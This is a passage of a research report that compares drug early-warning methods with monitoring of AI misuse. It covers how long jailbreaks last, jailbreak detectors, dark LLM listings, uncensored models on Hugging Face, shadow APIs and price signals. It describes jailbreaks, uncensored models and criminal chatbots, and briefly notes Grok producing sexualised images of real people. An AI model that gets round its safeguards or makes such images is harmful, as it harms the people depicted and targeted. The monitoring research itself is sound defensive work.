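Forum users in the Cambridge study complained from late 2024 that jailbreaks lasted a week at most. This is a rough impression, and the users may have been trying poor jailbreaks, but companies can now respond quickly. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its built-in safeguards may be months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate program that screens prompts is much easier to update.

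A jailbreak detector trained on prompts from early 2023 and then left unchanged became less accurate over the next nine months, as its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A second version was retrained every week on new prompts, using its own classifications as the correct labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in 1,000, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged version, and did as well as a version that received correct labels from people every week.

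Piet and colleagues attribute this success to reusable jailbreaks changing slowly, but their data may make the change look slower than it was. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the test are repeated samples of 76 templates from a website where users voted on them. The team counted each template as new on the day its votes peaked, when it might already have been circulating for weeks. It also drew half the samples in proportion to total votes, so older, popular templates kept reappearing. The test shows that weekly retraining can keep up with popular jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure how well the detector would have caught them in their first few days, or how well it would catch jailbreaks from attackers who study it and write prompts to avoid it.

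### How much delay a monitor can afford

If posts appear at random times, a weekly crawl finds them 3.5 days late on average. Testing them might take another two days. The total delay of 5.5 days is most of the life of a jailbreak that works for a week, but less than 1% of a drug trend that lasts two years.

| Monitoring routine | Average delay | Share of a seven-day jailbreak | Share of a two-year drug trend |
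|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly crawl, two days of testing | 5.5 days | 79% | 0.8% |
| Daily crawl, two days of testing | 2.5 days | 36% | 0.3% |
| Hourly crawl, two days of testing | 2 days | 29% | 0.3% |
| Hourly crawl, one hour of testing | 1.5 hours | 0.9% | Under 0.01% |

With a weekly crawl, two in seven of these jailbreaks would stop working before the monitor had finished testing them, which the average doesn't show. More frequent crawling helps, but testing soon accounts for most of the delay. An AI monitor would have to crawl and test within about an hour and a half to react as quickly, relative to how long the threat lasts, as a drug monitor with a weekly crawl.

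Two years is a reasonable but somewhat generous figure for a drug. The Flashback threads on individual opioids lasted 519 days on average, and a delay of 5.5 days is about 1% of that. For the shortest thread, which lasted 17 days, the same delay is about a third.

The table also assumes that the monitor reads the place where the jailbreak first appears. If it reads only websites that are 23 days behind Reddit and Discord, a jailbreak that works for seven days will have stopped working more than two weeks before the monitor could find it. The 23-day figure dates from 2023, and the lag may be shorter now. Such a late discovery cannot prevent anyone from using the original jailbreak, but it can still help a company recognise the next version if that version reuses much of the text.

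Fast monitoring is also of limited use if the company responds slowly. If it updates its screening program once a week, it will act on an alert 3.5 days later on average, so even the best routine in the table would lead to a fix only halfway through the time the jailbreak keeps working. The company would need to be able to add a single new jailbreak to its screening program on the day it receives the alert.

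Jailbreaks for downloaded models do not expire in this way, because the maker cannot change the copies that people already have. Some of these models hardly need a jailbreak. Dolly, an open-weight model from 2023, answered 86% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without one.

For downloaded models, a weekly crawl, as used in drug monitoring, is fast enough. But the alert can achieve less, because no company can block the jailbreak in copies people have already downloaded. It can still help the maker fix the next version and can warn the people whom misuse might harm, much as a drug alert warns users and hospitals about a substance already on the market.

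## Tracking vendor listings: drug shops and sellers of AI misuse tools

Most of the jailbreaks in these collections were free. Sellers of drugs or AI tools have to advertise, so a monitor can check their pages again later.

### Finding and counting drug shops

The EU drugs agency (EMCDDA) has searched the web for shops selling new drugs since 2006. Its *Online sales of new psychoactive substances/‘legal highs’* (2011) describes its method for the July 2011 search. Researchers prepared six search phrases in each of 20 languages, combining "buy" with terms such as "legal highs" or the name of a drug, and entered each phrase into three search engines. They checked the first 100 links and then continued until 20 in a row were irrelevant. The 360 searches therefore gave them at least 36,000 links to check, many presumably repeats. They counted a site only if it shipped psychoactive substances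 to at least one EU country. The search left out forums and social media, so it missed anyone who sold only there.

The second 2011 count found 631 online drug shops, compared with 314 in January 2011 and 170 a year before that. The researchers had improved their search phrases between the two 2011 counts, so they also reran the January phrases and got similar results. A joint EMCDDA–Europol report gives 690 shops for January 2012, and the EMCDDA identified 651 websites in 2013.

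Some of these were probably the same shop counted twice. I-TREND, a project in five European countries, built one program to find shops and another to copy product details from their pages. *I-Trend Project Overview* (Cadet-Taïrou and Martinez, 2017) reports that 18% of the active websites were duplicates, which shop owners had created to appear more often in search results. The share ranged from zero to 47%, depending on the country the shops were aimed at. Staff could not identify every duplicate by eye. During the project the number of websites rose while the number of separate shops fell, so a simple count of websites would have wrongly suggested a growing market. If 18% of the 651 websites in 2013 were duplicates, there were about 530 shops.

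For early warning, it is more useful to count how many shops sell each drug. These figures come from the agency's two counts in 2011:

| Substance | Shops, January | Shops, July | Share of all shops | Price for 10 g in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-2201 | 1 | 22 | 0.3% → 3.5% | €180–210 |
| Methoxetamine | 14 | 58 | 4.5% → 9.2% | €145–195 |
| 5-APB | 6 | 23 | 1.9% → 3.6% | €250–330 |
| MDPV | 25 | 32 | 8.0% → 5.1% | €115–239 |
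| 5-IAI | 25 | 27 | 8.0% → 4.3% | €95–120 |
| Mephedrone | 23 | 18 | 7.3% → 2.9% | €120–200 |

AM-2201, a synthetic cannabinoid, went from one shop to 22 in six months, which is the kind of rise a monitor should report. MDPV was in more shops in July than in January, but in a smaller share of them, because the total number of shops had doubled. The true numbers were probably higher, since some shops had over a hundred products and the researchers recorded only a sample from each. With six months between counts, they could not tell whether AM-2201 had spread in February or in June. CASSANDRA's weekly visits to ten shops would have narrowed that down but covered far fewer sellers.

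### Deciding which products are new

After copying the product pages, the software has to identify drugs already on record under other names. In 2011 shops sold MDAI as "Sparkle", methoxetamine as "MXE" and 6-APB as "Benzo Fury". A program without a list of synonyms would report each of these as a new product. I-TREND wrote software to match such names on forums, and its staff had to keep adding synonyms and misspellings. Matching a brand to a chemical is also reliable only if the seller has not changed the contents.

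Failed crawls can also create false discoveries. If a site is down on the day of a crawl, all its products seem to vanish, then seem new the following week. *Drugs and the Internet*, an Australian report on hidden markets, avoids this by treating any market that was fully or partly inaccessible as missing data.

Bruno, Poesiat and Matthews (2013), in *Monitoring the Internet for emerging psychoactive substances available to Australia*, checked shops every month from July 2011 to July 2012. They found 43 that sold stimulants or psychedelics to Australia. Each month, about ten new products appeared with only a brand name, such as "Charge", and about four with a chemical name.

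Almost 90% of the named chemicals were still on sale after six months, but almost half of the branded products had disappeared by then. Two-fifths of the shops closed within six months, so a chemical typically outlasted many of the shops that sold it. *The Dynamic Environment of Crypto Markets* found that drugs also outlasted sellers on hidden markets, where a quarter of the drugs were on sale every time the researchers checked.

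A monitor that raised an alert for every new brand would therefore have produced about 120 alerts a year, many for products that soon disappeared. One that raised alerts only for named chemicals would have produced about 48. European countries notified 49 new substances in 2011, so laboratories were already dealing with about that many. The two lists may have contained different drugs, because Bruno and colleagues counted anything new to their own records.

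Brands are still worth tracking. Cadet-Taïrou and Martinez found that brand names helped new drugs reach younger and less experienced users, especially in Poland and the United Kingdom. Seizure and poisoning records used only chemical names, so no branded product appeared on the project's lists of the most widely used drugs. Shop monitoring may therefore provide the only record of these products, with no other source to check it against.

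### What NPS.Finder counts as new

NPS.Finder, the crawler that Schifano's university coordinates, runs day and night. Deligianni et al. analysed what it collected from three websites (Chemicalfrog, Legitrcvendorsusa and DrugsData) between January and September 2023. After removing two duplicates, they had 368 entries. They excluded 120 that were already in the crawler's database and another 90 for which there was too little evidence that the substance was psychoactive or that people misused it, which left 158.

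That means they kept 158 of the 248 entries that were new to the database, or 64%. This is a lenient measure of precision, because it counts how often the team accepted what its own crawler had found, without requiring a laboratory to confirm that anyone was selling or taking the substance. One researcher reviewed every entry, and three colleagues checked the decisions.

The team also used "new" to mean new to the database. The 158 include carbamazepine, a long-established epilepsy medicine; piperine, the compound that makes black pepper hot; and xylazine, the veterinary sedative that dealers in the United States were already mixing into opioids. The team kept medicines, plant products and drug metabolites if people discussed them online in connection with misuse. Schifano explains that the EU and UN agencies list a substance only after somebody has seized it, analysed it and reported it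 to them.

By that standard, far fewer drugs were new. The EU agency described 26 over the same nine months, and UNODC described 31. Even if all 26 EU substances were among the 158, only about 10% of the 248 entries would have matched an EU notification from that period. The share could be lower, because the study compares totals and drug classes but doesn't match individual names. It could also rise if countries reported more of the 158 later.

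Deligianni et al. say the larger number does not make the crawler better than official systems. Some of the compounds seem to have reached the web through laboratory reports or toxicology alerts, in which case a laboratory found them before the crawler did. The analysis also appeared in July 2026, nearly three years after the crawl ended. A continuous crawler gives early warning only if people review its findings promptly.

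### Dark LLM listings in 2023

The most detailed study of AI misuse listings, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), describes the market's first year. The researchers used 145 search terms related to language models to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums. After filtering with GPT-4 and checking by hand, they found 25 that advertised an AI service for crime, or about one in 530. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* later found a proportion close to this on three forums.

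The 25 listings advertised 14 services from 11 sellers, and one seller posted 11 of the listings. The first appeared on 12 April 2023, and the total rose from 2 to 12 during July and August.

Of the 212 "malicious services" that Lin and colleagues counted, 198 were chatbots that people had set up on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary platforms for sharing chatbots. Keyword searches on those platforms returned 749 chatbots, and software flagged 571 as suspicious. The team sent each flagged chatbot a set of malicious requests three times and counted it if at least one answer was usable. These chatbots could do harm, but most of the 212 services were not commercial products, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were selling AI for crime.

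| Service | Advertised price in 2023 | Did the researchers get access? | Working in March 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Yes | Yes |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | Yes | Yes |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Yes | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Yes | No |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | Yes | No |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | No | Unknown |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | No | Unknown |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | No | Unknown |

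The team paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received nothing. Other buyers complained of similar problems with WormGPT and FraudGPT. Public records show that the two cryptocurrency addresses WormGPT used nevertheless received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, but not how many buyers got a working product. The number of customers can't be calculated by dividing this total by the monthly price of €109 either, because the 27 Bitcoin payments averaged about $990 and the 57 Ethereum payments about $27.

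Listings also outlived the services they advertised. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, but only four of the nine services the team had obtained still worked. Three had failed because OpenAI retired the models they depended on, and two because their websites shut down. A monitor that counted only active listings would have reported a stable market and missed these failures.

### From criminal chatbots to cheap access

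Since late 2024, the forum trade has moved away from chatbots with criminal brand names. Hughes and colleagues describe a lively market in accounts for the main commercial chatbots. Buyers often want a cheap premium account because they keep reaching their usage limits. Other users ask for help getting around bans, as they used to for social media accounts. By 2026 some of the offers were fake, including upgrades to Claude's more expensive plans.

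Much of this trade takes place in the open. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell discounted access to leading models, including in countries where the AI company does not offer it. It attributes the demand partly to students and academics who cannot afford the official price or live in one of those countries. Such a listing breaks the AI company's rules but is weak evidence that the buyer plans a crime. As the title suggests, some sellers supply a different model from the one they advertise.

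Access can also be free. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 public software projects that let other programs use the free access AI companies offer on their own websites and apps. The projects drew on 64 AI services. Of the 62 services whose terms the team could find, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

The team reports that 93% of the projects dated from 2026, which suggests very fast growth. Some of that growth may not be real, because a search in late 2026 misses older projects that their owners have deleted. Copying also inflates the count, much as duplicate websites did for drug shops. Ninety of the projects shared parts of their development history with others. The study covers people who evade payment and usage limits, regardless of how they then use the model. Whoever runs a misuse monitor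 would have to decide whether to include people who want free programming help.

Stolen access keys are harder to count. A key is a code that lets software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. Sellers of cheap access have no reason to say whether it comes from a stolen key, a shared subscription or a free trial. Hou and colleagues mention one service, Poison Claude, that advertised a discount and, according to the security company Okta, relied on promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business. A monitor who saw only the listing could easily have mistaken it for a seller of stolen keys. Only a key's owner or the company that issued it is likely to have records showing whether it was stolen.

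### Altered models on public hubs

People don't need to buy access to a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face, the largest public library of such models, hosted about 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing them all on one computer, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 13 years, not counting the time to test them.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* therefore searched for altered models by tracing the models and datasets they came from. A model's page often lists the earlier model it was built from and the data used to retrain it. If the earlier model does not refuse harmful requests, or if the training data has been stripped of every refusal, the new model probably does not refuse either. The researchers built a network from these links, labelled 1,218 models and 171 datasets whose nature they knew, and trained software to classify the rest.

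The page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, one model in the study, did not describe its safeguards, but it named a training dataset known to contain harmful material. In tests, the model answered 93% of harmful requests. An analyst could suspect such behavior from the dataset, much as a chemist suspects that a new molecule will act like an opioid when it closely resembles a known one.

The software examined 17,104 models and classified 11,598 as uncensored. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored. That result would have been unlikely if more than about 4% of the 11,598 had been misclassified, so the software's precision is very good. These tests do not measure recall. The 17,104 models were only about 2% of the library, and the researchers' starting examples may have led them to parts of it where uncensored models are common.

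"Uncensored" also covers models that nobody altered for harmful use. Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads, is on the list because its maker released it without safeguards, as a base for other developers to build on. Counting it is reasonable when asking which models will answer a harmful request, but misleading as a measure of how many people want one for crime. Many entries may also be near-copies, because people often upload separate versions of a model compressed to run on smaller computers.

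The researchers examined 188 web applications and identified 52 that ran on uncensored models, for purposes ranging from erotic role-play to writing malicious code. Another 229 applications on GitHub used such models.

A model hub is a good place for early warning because an upload is public from the first day and its page often lists the parent model. A monitor could check each day's uploads for links to known uncensored models or datasets, then test the few that people had started to use. This would miss a model if its uploader left the page blank or listed a false parent. Removing a model may also achieve little, since a third of the uncensored models had already spread to at least one of five other platforms.

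### What has to exist behind a listing

An honest listing for an unfamiliar chemical means that someone has made it and that the shop or its supplier can ship it. But the shop may be lying, and the EMCDDA made no purchases, so it could not tell whether orders arrived or what was in them. A real supply is more likely when several unrelated shops offer the same chemical.

An AI seller needs much less to start than a drug seller. Renaming an existing chatbot takes minutes, and the same copy can serve any number of customers. The 212 services and chatbots that Lin and colleagues studied ran on only eight known models. So 20 new brands in a month might reflect 20 new capabilities or a single model sold under different names. Even if the sellers were unrelated, the new brands would not be proof of a new capability, because they could all be using the same public model.

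For AI tools, the closest equivalent to the molecule is the model behind the product, and monitors should try to record it. Listings seldom give reliable information about the model, but they usually contain contact details, payment addresses, screenshots and links to the seller's website. Monitors can use these to link several brands to one seller, as with the person who posted 11 of the 25 listings in 2023. Counting sellers as well as brands would correct for some of the duplication, though a careful seller can use different details each time.

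It is also hard to interpret why a listing disappears. A drug that disappears from every shop has probably become illegal, unpopular or difficult to obtain, but an AI listing may disappear because the service failed, or stay up for months after the service has failed.

The shop-monitoring method therefore transfers well for finding open sellers and recording what they claim, but less well for measuring supply, because the number of listings has little to do with the number of working tools.

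### Could prices measure how well safeguards work?

Hughes and colleagues propose using listings to track the price of outputs that safeguards are supposed to block, a method that does not depend on counting the listings. Their example is a "nudify" service, which uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude image, typically without that person's consent. In 2023 a seller on one forum charged $1 for one picture, $8 for 10, $40 for 50 and $75 for 90.

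Few people would pay if a free mainstream tool made the same picture on request, so the fact that customers do pay suggests that safeguards cause at least some difficulty. A falling price might mean that safeguards are becoming easier to get round. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers actually face, whereas a laboratory test shows what a skilled researcher can do. But the idea rests on one price list from one seller, so it is only a proposal for research.

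Prices of different products can be hard to compare. The EMCDDA thought that legal controls might push drug prices up, as seemed to happen with mephedrone. Yet in July 2011, 10 g of 5-APB, which no EU country controlled, cost €250–330, while MDPV and mephedrone, which many countries had banned, cost no more than €239. These prices by weight are not comparable because a dose of one drug may weigh much less than a dose of another. Similarly, the price of a monthly chatbot subscription cannot be compared with a price per picture. A useful series would follow the price of one clearly defined product over time.

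Even then, several other things could move the price:

- **Running costs.** If it becomes cheaper to generate an image, sellers can charge less even though safeguards have not changed.
- **Competition.** The seller of EscapeGPT advertised a lower price than WormGPT's. In 2026 forum users also complained of falling prices for ordinary programming work, which AI safeguards do not restrict.
- **Free alternatives.** An uncensored image model that people can run at home may push the price towards zero while the safeguards on commercial models remain strong.
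- **Fraud.** Somebody who never intends to deliver can advertise any price. In Lin and colleagues' study, the most expensive subscription was one that the researchers paid for and never received.
- **The official price.** The cost of a resold account depends on what the AI company charges, its usage limits and the countries it serves. It would be a poor measure of how often the model refuses harmful requests.

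Strong safeguards could also remove the price evidence. If nobody could get round the safeguards, honest sellers would leave the market and only frauds would still list prices.

Comparing prices with those of an unrestricted product would deal with some of these problems. Suppose a forbidden image costs $1.00 and an ordinary AI image of similar quality costs $0.10. A year later they cost $0.40 and $0.04. The forbidden image is 60% cheaper but still costs ten times as much as the ordinary one, so the fall probably reflects cheaper technology. If the ordinary image had stayed at $0.10, weaker safeguards would be a more likely explanation, though a new free model could have had the same effect.

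A sudden change in safeguards offers a better test, because running costs and competition are unlikely to change much within a few weeks. Researchers have used this approach to compare forum posts about a drug before and after a ban. Early 2026 would have been a good time to try it with AI images, because Grok, the chatbot built into X, began to produce sexualised pictures of real people with few restrictions. If Hughes and colleagues are right, paid nudify services should have lost customers or cut their prices soon afterwards. To check the prices, somebody would have needed to start recording them from the same sellers before the change, since a seller can edit a listing and leave no trace of the old price.

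## Whether user endorsement shows real use

A listing shows only what a seller offers, so a monitor also needs some sign that people want the product and can use it. Replies, ratings and reports of success are easy to collect, and drug researchers have long counted them to estimate a substance's popularity. These counts measure attention fairly well, but attention is a weak indicator of use for drugs and an even weaker one for AI tools.

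### What drug forums can count

In the study that found nine of 15 drugs on Drugs-Forum by the date of their EU notification, Rhumorbarbe and colleagues also estimated the popularity of 42 drugs. They could measure it by the number of threads about a drug, or by the number of views, replies or different participants those threads had. For every drug, the correlation between any two measures was above 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

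Any of the four measures would have given similar results, so the team chose reply counts based on how the forum works. View counts depend on how the website treats repeat visits, and many viewers may have no interest in taking the drug. Thread counts depend on whether users gather everything about a drug in one long thread or start a new thread for each question. Moderators start more threads than other users, which distorts a count of thread authors.

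The counts of views, replies, authors and threads all come from the same conversations, so the high correlations between them do not show that replies measure drug use. If a newspaper reports a death and a thousand worried people visit the forum, all four counts will rise together, even if none of the visitors has taken the drug. Testing a measure of use requires a record from outside the forum. Rhumorbarbe and colleagues suggest waste water, seizures and drug-testing programmes, but did not compare their popularity figures with any of these.

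The researchers warn that bad effects can also drive discussion, which they call "reverse popularity". Replies about the drug 2C-B-FLY jumped in October 2009 because of three threads about its possible harm, which followed an incident. Two months earlier, replies about mCPP had risen after a Dutch testing programme found it in tablets. On a chart, both drugs would seem to be growing more popular just as users were learning of a reason to avoid them. These spikes are still useful for early warning, since sudden alarm about a drug deserves an alert too. The researchers propose alerts for any sudden rise, whether the comments are good or bad, but someone would have to read the threads to tell which.

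They also warn that discussion can fall while use continues, because old threads already answer most questions. Replies about most of the 42 drugs declined over time, but some of that decline may come from the method. The crawler recorded each thread's start date and total replies, and the team seems to have assigned all the replies to the start date. A reply written in 2015 to a 2009 thread would then count toward 2009, and older threads have had longer to collect replies.

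### House rules and silent members

Reply counts also depend on who is willing and able to post. *Online drug user-led harm reduction in Hungary* (Móró and Rácz, 2013) describes Daath, a website for people interested in psychedelic drugs. Of its 8,477 registered members, 59% had never commented, and in one year just 564 people wrote all 10,205 comments. New members had to pass a 12-question test, which the site kept hard enough to fail about half of them. The software then limited each person to between eight and 12 comments a day. When some regulars began to phone and email each other, they talked less on the public board, so a drop in comments could have meant that members were growing closer.

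Such differences make it risky to compare forums. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes an automated account, DarkBot, that asked questions on two forums to draw out information about crime. DarkBot received 3.39 replies per thread on BHW and 0.74 on Dread. It asked more questions per thread on BHW, but it also received about two and a half times as many replies per question there. Three replies to a thread may therefore be normal on BHW but a sign of enthusiasm on Dread.

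Nobody openly accused DarkBot of being a bot, although moderators suspended cruder bots during the same period. Any count of distinct authors may therefore include an unknown share of bots.

A trip report, in which someone describes taking a drug, is better evidence of use than a reply because its author at least claims to have used the product. Soussan and Kjellgren (2014), in *Harm reduction and knowledge exchange*, read 13,082 posts from the busiest threads about new drugs on three forums, including Bluelight and Drugs-Forum. The first people to try a substance often recorded the dose and the time of each effect, as they would in a laboratory experiment. People who had not tried the drug posted in the same threads to ask what it was like. Counting only the separate people who say they took the drug would exclude those questions, but someone has to read the posts to do this.

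### Reviews as an estimate of sales

Hidden drug markets come closer to recording sales, because buyers can review what they ordered. Researchers commonly estimate sales by multiplying the number of reviews by the price, so 100 reviews of a $30 product suggest $3,000 in sales.

*Traveling the Silk Road* (2012) uses buyer reviews to estimate sales on the first big hidden drug market. Its estimate can be too high because sellers can open buyer accounts and praise themselves. It can be too low because buyers usually leave one review per order, however much they bought, and because some sales go through hidden listings that researchers don't see. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) treats the number of ratings as a lower bound on sales, since not every buyer leaves one, but that holds only if fake reviews are rare. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) leaves open whether its estimates are too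 high or too low, because it had no information on how the markets regulated feedback or whether anyone removed fakes.

The Dutch police made a proper test possible when they seized the database of Hansa, a hidden market, in July 2017. Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement by Proxy*, compared it with what they had copied from Hansa's public pages over the previous two years. From those pages they would have put the market's total revenue at $13.1 million. Every review in the database would have given $27.4 million, and the payment and order records came to $50.1 million. The team traced the losses in detail for March 2017:

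| Basis of the estimate | Revenue, March 2017 | Share of the amount buyers paid |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the team had copied | $1.18 million | 31% |
| All reviews in the database | $2.55 million | 66% |
| All orders, counted as one item each | $3.36 million | 87% |
| All orders, with actual quantities | $3.71 million | 96% |
| All orders, with shipping | $3.85 million | 100% |

Missing pages caused the largest loss, and buyers who left no review caused the next largest.

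Sales estimates based on reviews would still show trends correctly if they were always too low by the same proportion. On Hansa the proportion seems to have varied, since reviews accounted for 66% of revenue in March 2017 but 55% over the market's whole life. The two totals come partly from different records, which may explain some of the gap. If the rest of the gap is real, estimated sales could fall by up to a sixth just because fewer buyers left reviews.

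The copied pages also distorted which products looked popular. Listings the team captured averaged 2.9 reviews, compared with 1.3 for those it missed. The team captured about 77% of the listings for digital goods but only 35% of those for cannabis. Without a correction for this difference, digital goods would look more than twice as common, relative to cannabis, as they were.

Some researchers avoid reviews altogether. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) examines a market in stolen user profiles, which criminals buy to impersonate people online, and counts the profiles that sold within a day of appearing. The count covered only about 18% of new profiles and missed about half of all sales, which came after the first day. To estimate total sales, the paper therefore multiplies the count by ten, rounded down from roughly 11. The method suits goods whose listings disappear when they are sold. It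 would not work for a chatbot subscription, which stays listed however many people sign up.

Even accurate sales figures would be a poor measure of how many people use a dark LLM, because they would include payments from buyers who were scammed. The researchers who paid for WormGPT in 2023 received nothing, but their payment would have counted as a sale.

### Comments on AI posts

Sundriyal and colleagues tested whether AI attracts unusual interest on Dread by comparing the number of comments on 232 posts that mentioned AI with the number on other posts, all made after ChatGPT's release. They report a rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI post has more comments than a randomly chosen other post, minus the chance that it has fewer. Zero means no difference, and 1 means that the AI post always has more.

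| Subject of the communities | AI posts | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 135 | 0.03 (no significant difference) |
| Fraud methods and refunds | 60 | 0.18 |
| Stolen cards and skimmers | 29 | 0.37 |
| All communities | 232 | 0.13 |

The overall figure of 0.13 is small. It means that an AI post has more comments than another post in about 56 or 57 of 100 comparisons, counting ties as half. In the hacking community, where most of the AI posts were, AI posts got about as many comments as other posts. The largest difference was in the communities for stolen cards, where AI posts had a median of eight comments and other posts had four, but that result is based on only 29 posts.

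Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as a novelty effect, because AI drew the most extra comments in communities that rarely mentioned it. That seems plausible, but it is a problem for using comments to find misuse, because the community that talked about AI most, and so perhaps knew most about it, would have produced no signal.

The number of comments a post gets on Dread seems to depend on its subject as well as on how interested people are. Posts about money laundering had a median of four comments, compared with two each for bank fraud and fake documents. The researchers suggest that laundering is complicated enough to prompt follow-up questions, while people interested in bank fraud or fake documents may continue in private messages. If so, posts may get the fewest comments on subjects where people are actually doing business.

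### Requests, reviews and results

The text of the replies shows what the counts miss. Many of the replies about dark LLMs that Hughes and colleagues studied were requests for free access, from people who had not used the tool yet. Others had used one and pasted in their chats to show that it would discuss crime. The pasted answers were mostly very general, so they are evidence that the chatbot did not refuse, but not that anyone could do something new with it.

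Credible reports of success were rare for dark LLMs but more common for uses where AI seemed to work, such as mass-producing web articles. Users discussed this practice less once they knew how to do it, so tracking replies alone would have wrongly suggested that it was dying out.

Successful users may also keep quiet. One forum member wrote in 2023 that the few who succeed at money-making schemes avoid attention, while some of those who fail present themselves as gurus. Hughes and colleagues argue that working methods would surface anyway because showing them off brings status and customers. Their argument applies less to someone who uses a tool only for their own crimes.

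An honest success report can also be wrong. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to speed up their work but took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people have probably not become better at judging their own productivity. A user's claim that a tool saved hours is therefore weaker evidence than a finished program that other people can run.

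### Manufactured approval

Fake reviews seemed rare on Silk Road. Based on casual observation, the study attributes this to sellers having a good reputation to lose and little to gain. The deterrent is weaker for sellers of AI tools, because an exposed seller can relist the same chatbot under a new brand. Forum replies are also easier to fake than market reviews. A reply requires only an account, whereas a dishonest seller has to stage a purchase if the market accepts reviews only from buyers.

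Average ratings are of little help. *Dealing with Uncertainty* notes that sellers on legal platforms tend to have very high ratings because buyers rarely leave bad ones. A monitor would learn more from reading the few complaints.

Signs of popularity are especially unreliable on cybercrime forums because some members make money by faking them. Hughes and colleagues describe people who sell followers, build up Reddit accounts with high scores and use bots to hype cryptocurrencies. Anyone with those skills could push a jailbreak or chatbot up a ranking based on upvotes.

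Forum owners can also skew the opinions that appear on their forums. When some forums introduced official chatbots, some users approved, but other threads suggested that accounts too critical of the owner were being banned. If so, the remaining comments would have looked more favourable than members' actual views.

Some members publish chatbot-written guides to build a reputation rather than to promote a product, and they may describe techniques they have never tried. In late 2025 one user publicly mocked an unnamed member for changing their username and tone and using AI to pose as a cryptocurrency expert. Ten chatbot-written guides to the same jailbreak could look like ten independent endorsements even if all ten authors started from the same news story.

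### Downloads, copies and repeated reports

Downloading a model takes slightly more commitment than posting a comment, and the platform counts downloads automatically. But people may want a model mainly for ordinary purposes, as with Mistral-7B-v0.1, the popular base model that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts as uncensored. One person or automated system can also download the same file many times. Download counts are more informative for models retrained for criminal purposes, which have fewer innocent uses, though researchers and curious people will download those too.

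Forks, which are copies of a software project that other people can develop separately, have a similar weakness. A fork may be the start of a new tool or a copy that nobody opens again. Later changes to a fork would be better evidence of real use, because somebody had to make them.

All these counts miss private use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that skilled forum users shared instructions for building criminal chatbots from uncensored models instead of buying them. One user posted the code for DarkGPT, a chatbot that people can run on their own computers. A reader who follows the instructions may download the model once and never appear in a seller's reviews or on the forum again.

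Repeated, independent reports of success look like the best public measure because they are the closest equivalent to trip reports. A useful report would include the model and version, the date and a specific result. The analyst would exclude the seller's posts, count accounts that post the same wording as one source and give less weight to accounts created that week. Suppose a jailbreak thread has 60 replies. Thirty ask for a copy, 15 are jokes or thanks, ten say only that the jailbreak works and five describe a result. If two of those five come from new accounts with nearly identical wording, the thread contains at most three useful reports, or at most four if a real user is behind the pair.

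This procedure is reasonable but untested. Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Sundriyal and colleagues compared success reports with a record of actual use, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* did not compare downloads with one. Such a check would need outside evidence of the kind the seized Hansa database provided for market reviews.

### Why people share, and why they keep quiet

Drug users have a strong reason to tell each other the truth. Soussan and Kjellgren found that concern for safety was present in every subject users discussed. Users warned each other about side effects, bad batches and dangerous combinations, and helped people who were frightened while intoxicated. They reported both good and bad experiences, and the first people to try a substance told the others if it seemed safe. Users give up almost nothing by posting a warning, and the drug works just as well after a thousand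 people have read about it.

The forums did not allow members to advertise drugs or link to sellers, so people who wanted a supplier asked for a private message. Public posts are therefore a better source on what a drug does than on where people get it. Soussan and Kjellgren also cite earlier research that found some forum users seeking out dangerous drug use, so a warning may occasionally attract people to a drug.

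Someone with a jailbreak for a commercial chatbot has a reason to keep it secret, because publicity can make it stop working sooner. Criminals already guard other methods this way. Hughes and colleagues report that developers sell their scripts at first and give them away once they have become less effective. If people do the same with jailbreaks, free sharing and grateful replies may surge when a jailbreak is nearly worthless, and the most valuable jailbreaks will have no endorsements.

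Some people publish jailbreaks anyway, for status, for fun or to attract customers. Readers have a practical reason to reply about whether a jailbreak still works, because one that worked yesterday may fail today. When replies change from "works" to "patched", a monitor can estimate when the company fixed the problem, but the number of replies is weak evidence of how many people used the jailbreak.

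For open-weight models, the incentives are more like those on drug forums, because nobody can patch downloaded copies, so someone who has a jailbreak loses nothing by sharing it. Like trip reports, reports about these jailbreaks can accumulate for months without going out of date. Endorsement is therefore likely to be most informative about jailbreaks for the older, weaker models that people run themselves, and least informative about new jailbreaks for leading commercial models.

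## Checking what is sold: laboratory tests of drugs and trials of AI tools

Customers' reports cannot establish which chemical or model a product contains, so somebody has to obtain and test it. Drug researchers have done this for years, and a few teams have now tried it with criminal AI tools.

### What arrived in the post

I-TREND, the five-country project that counted drug shops, also tested what the shops sold. *Online test purchased new psychoactive substances in 5 different European countries* (Brunt, Atkinson and colleagues, 2017) describes how teams in France, the United Kingdom, Poland and the Czech Republic each picked about ten new drugs and tried to order every one from four shops. They posed as private customers and paid by card or bank transfer. The Dutch team instead used samples that people had bought online and taken to a drug-checking service. Of 200 products, 18 never arrived,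 and the laboratories completed 182 analyses.

The laboratories mostly combined chromatography, which separates a mixture into its ingredients, with mass spectrometry, which breaks each ingredient into fragments and measures their masses. A chemist identifies the drug by comparing its fragment pattern with that of a pure reference standard.

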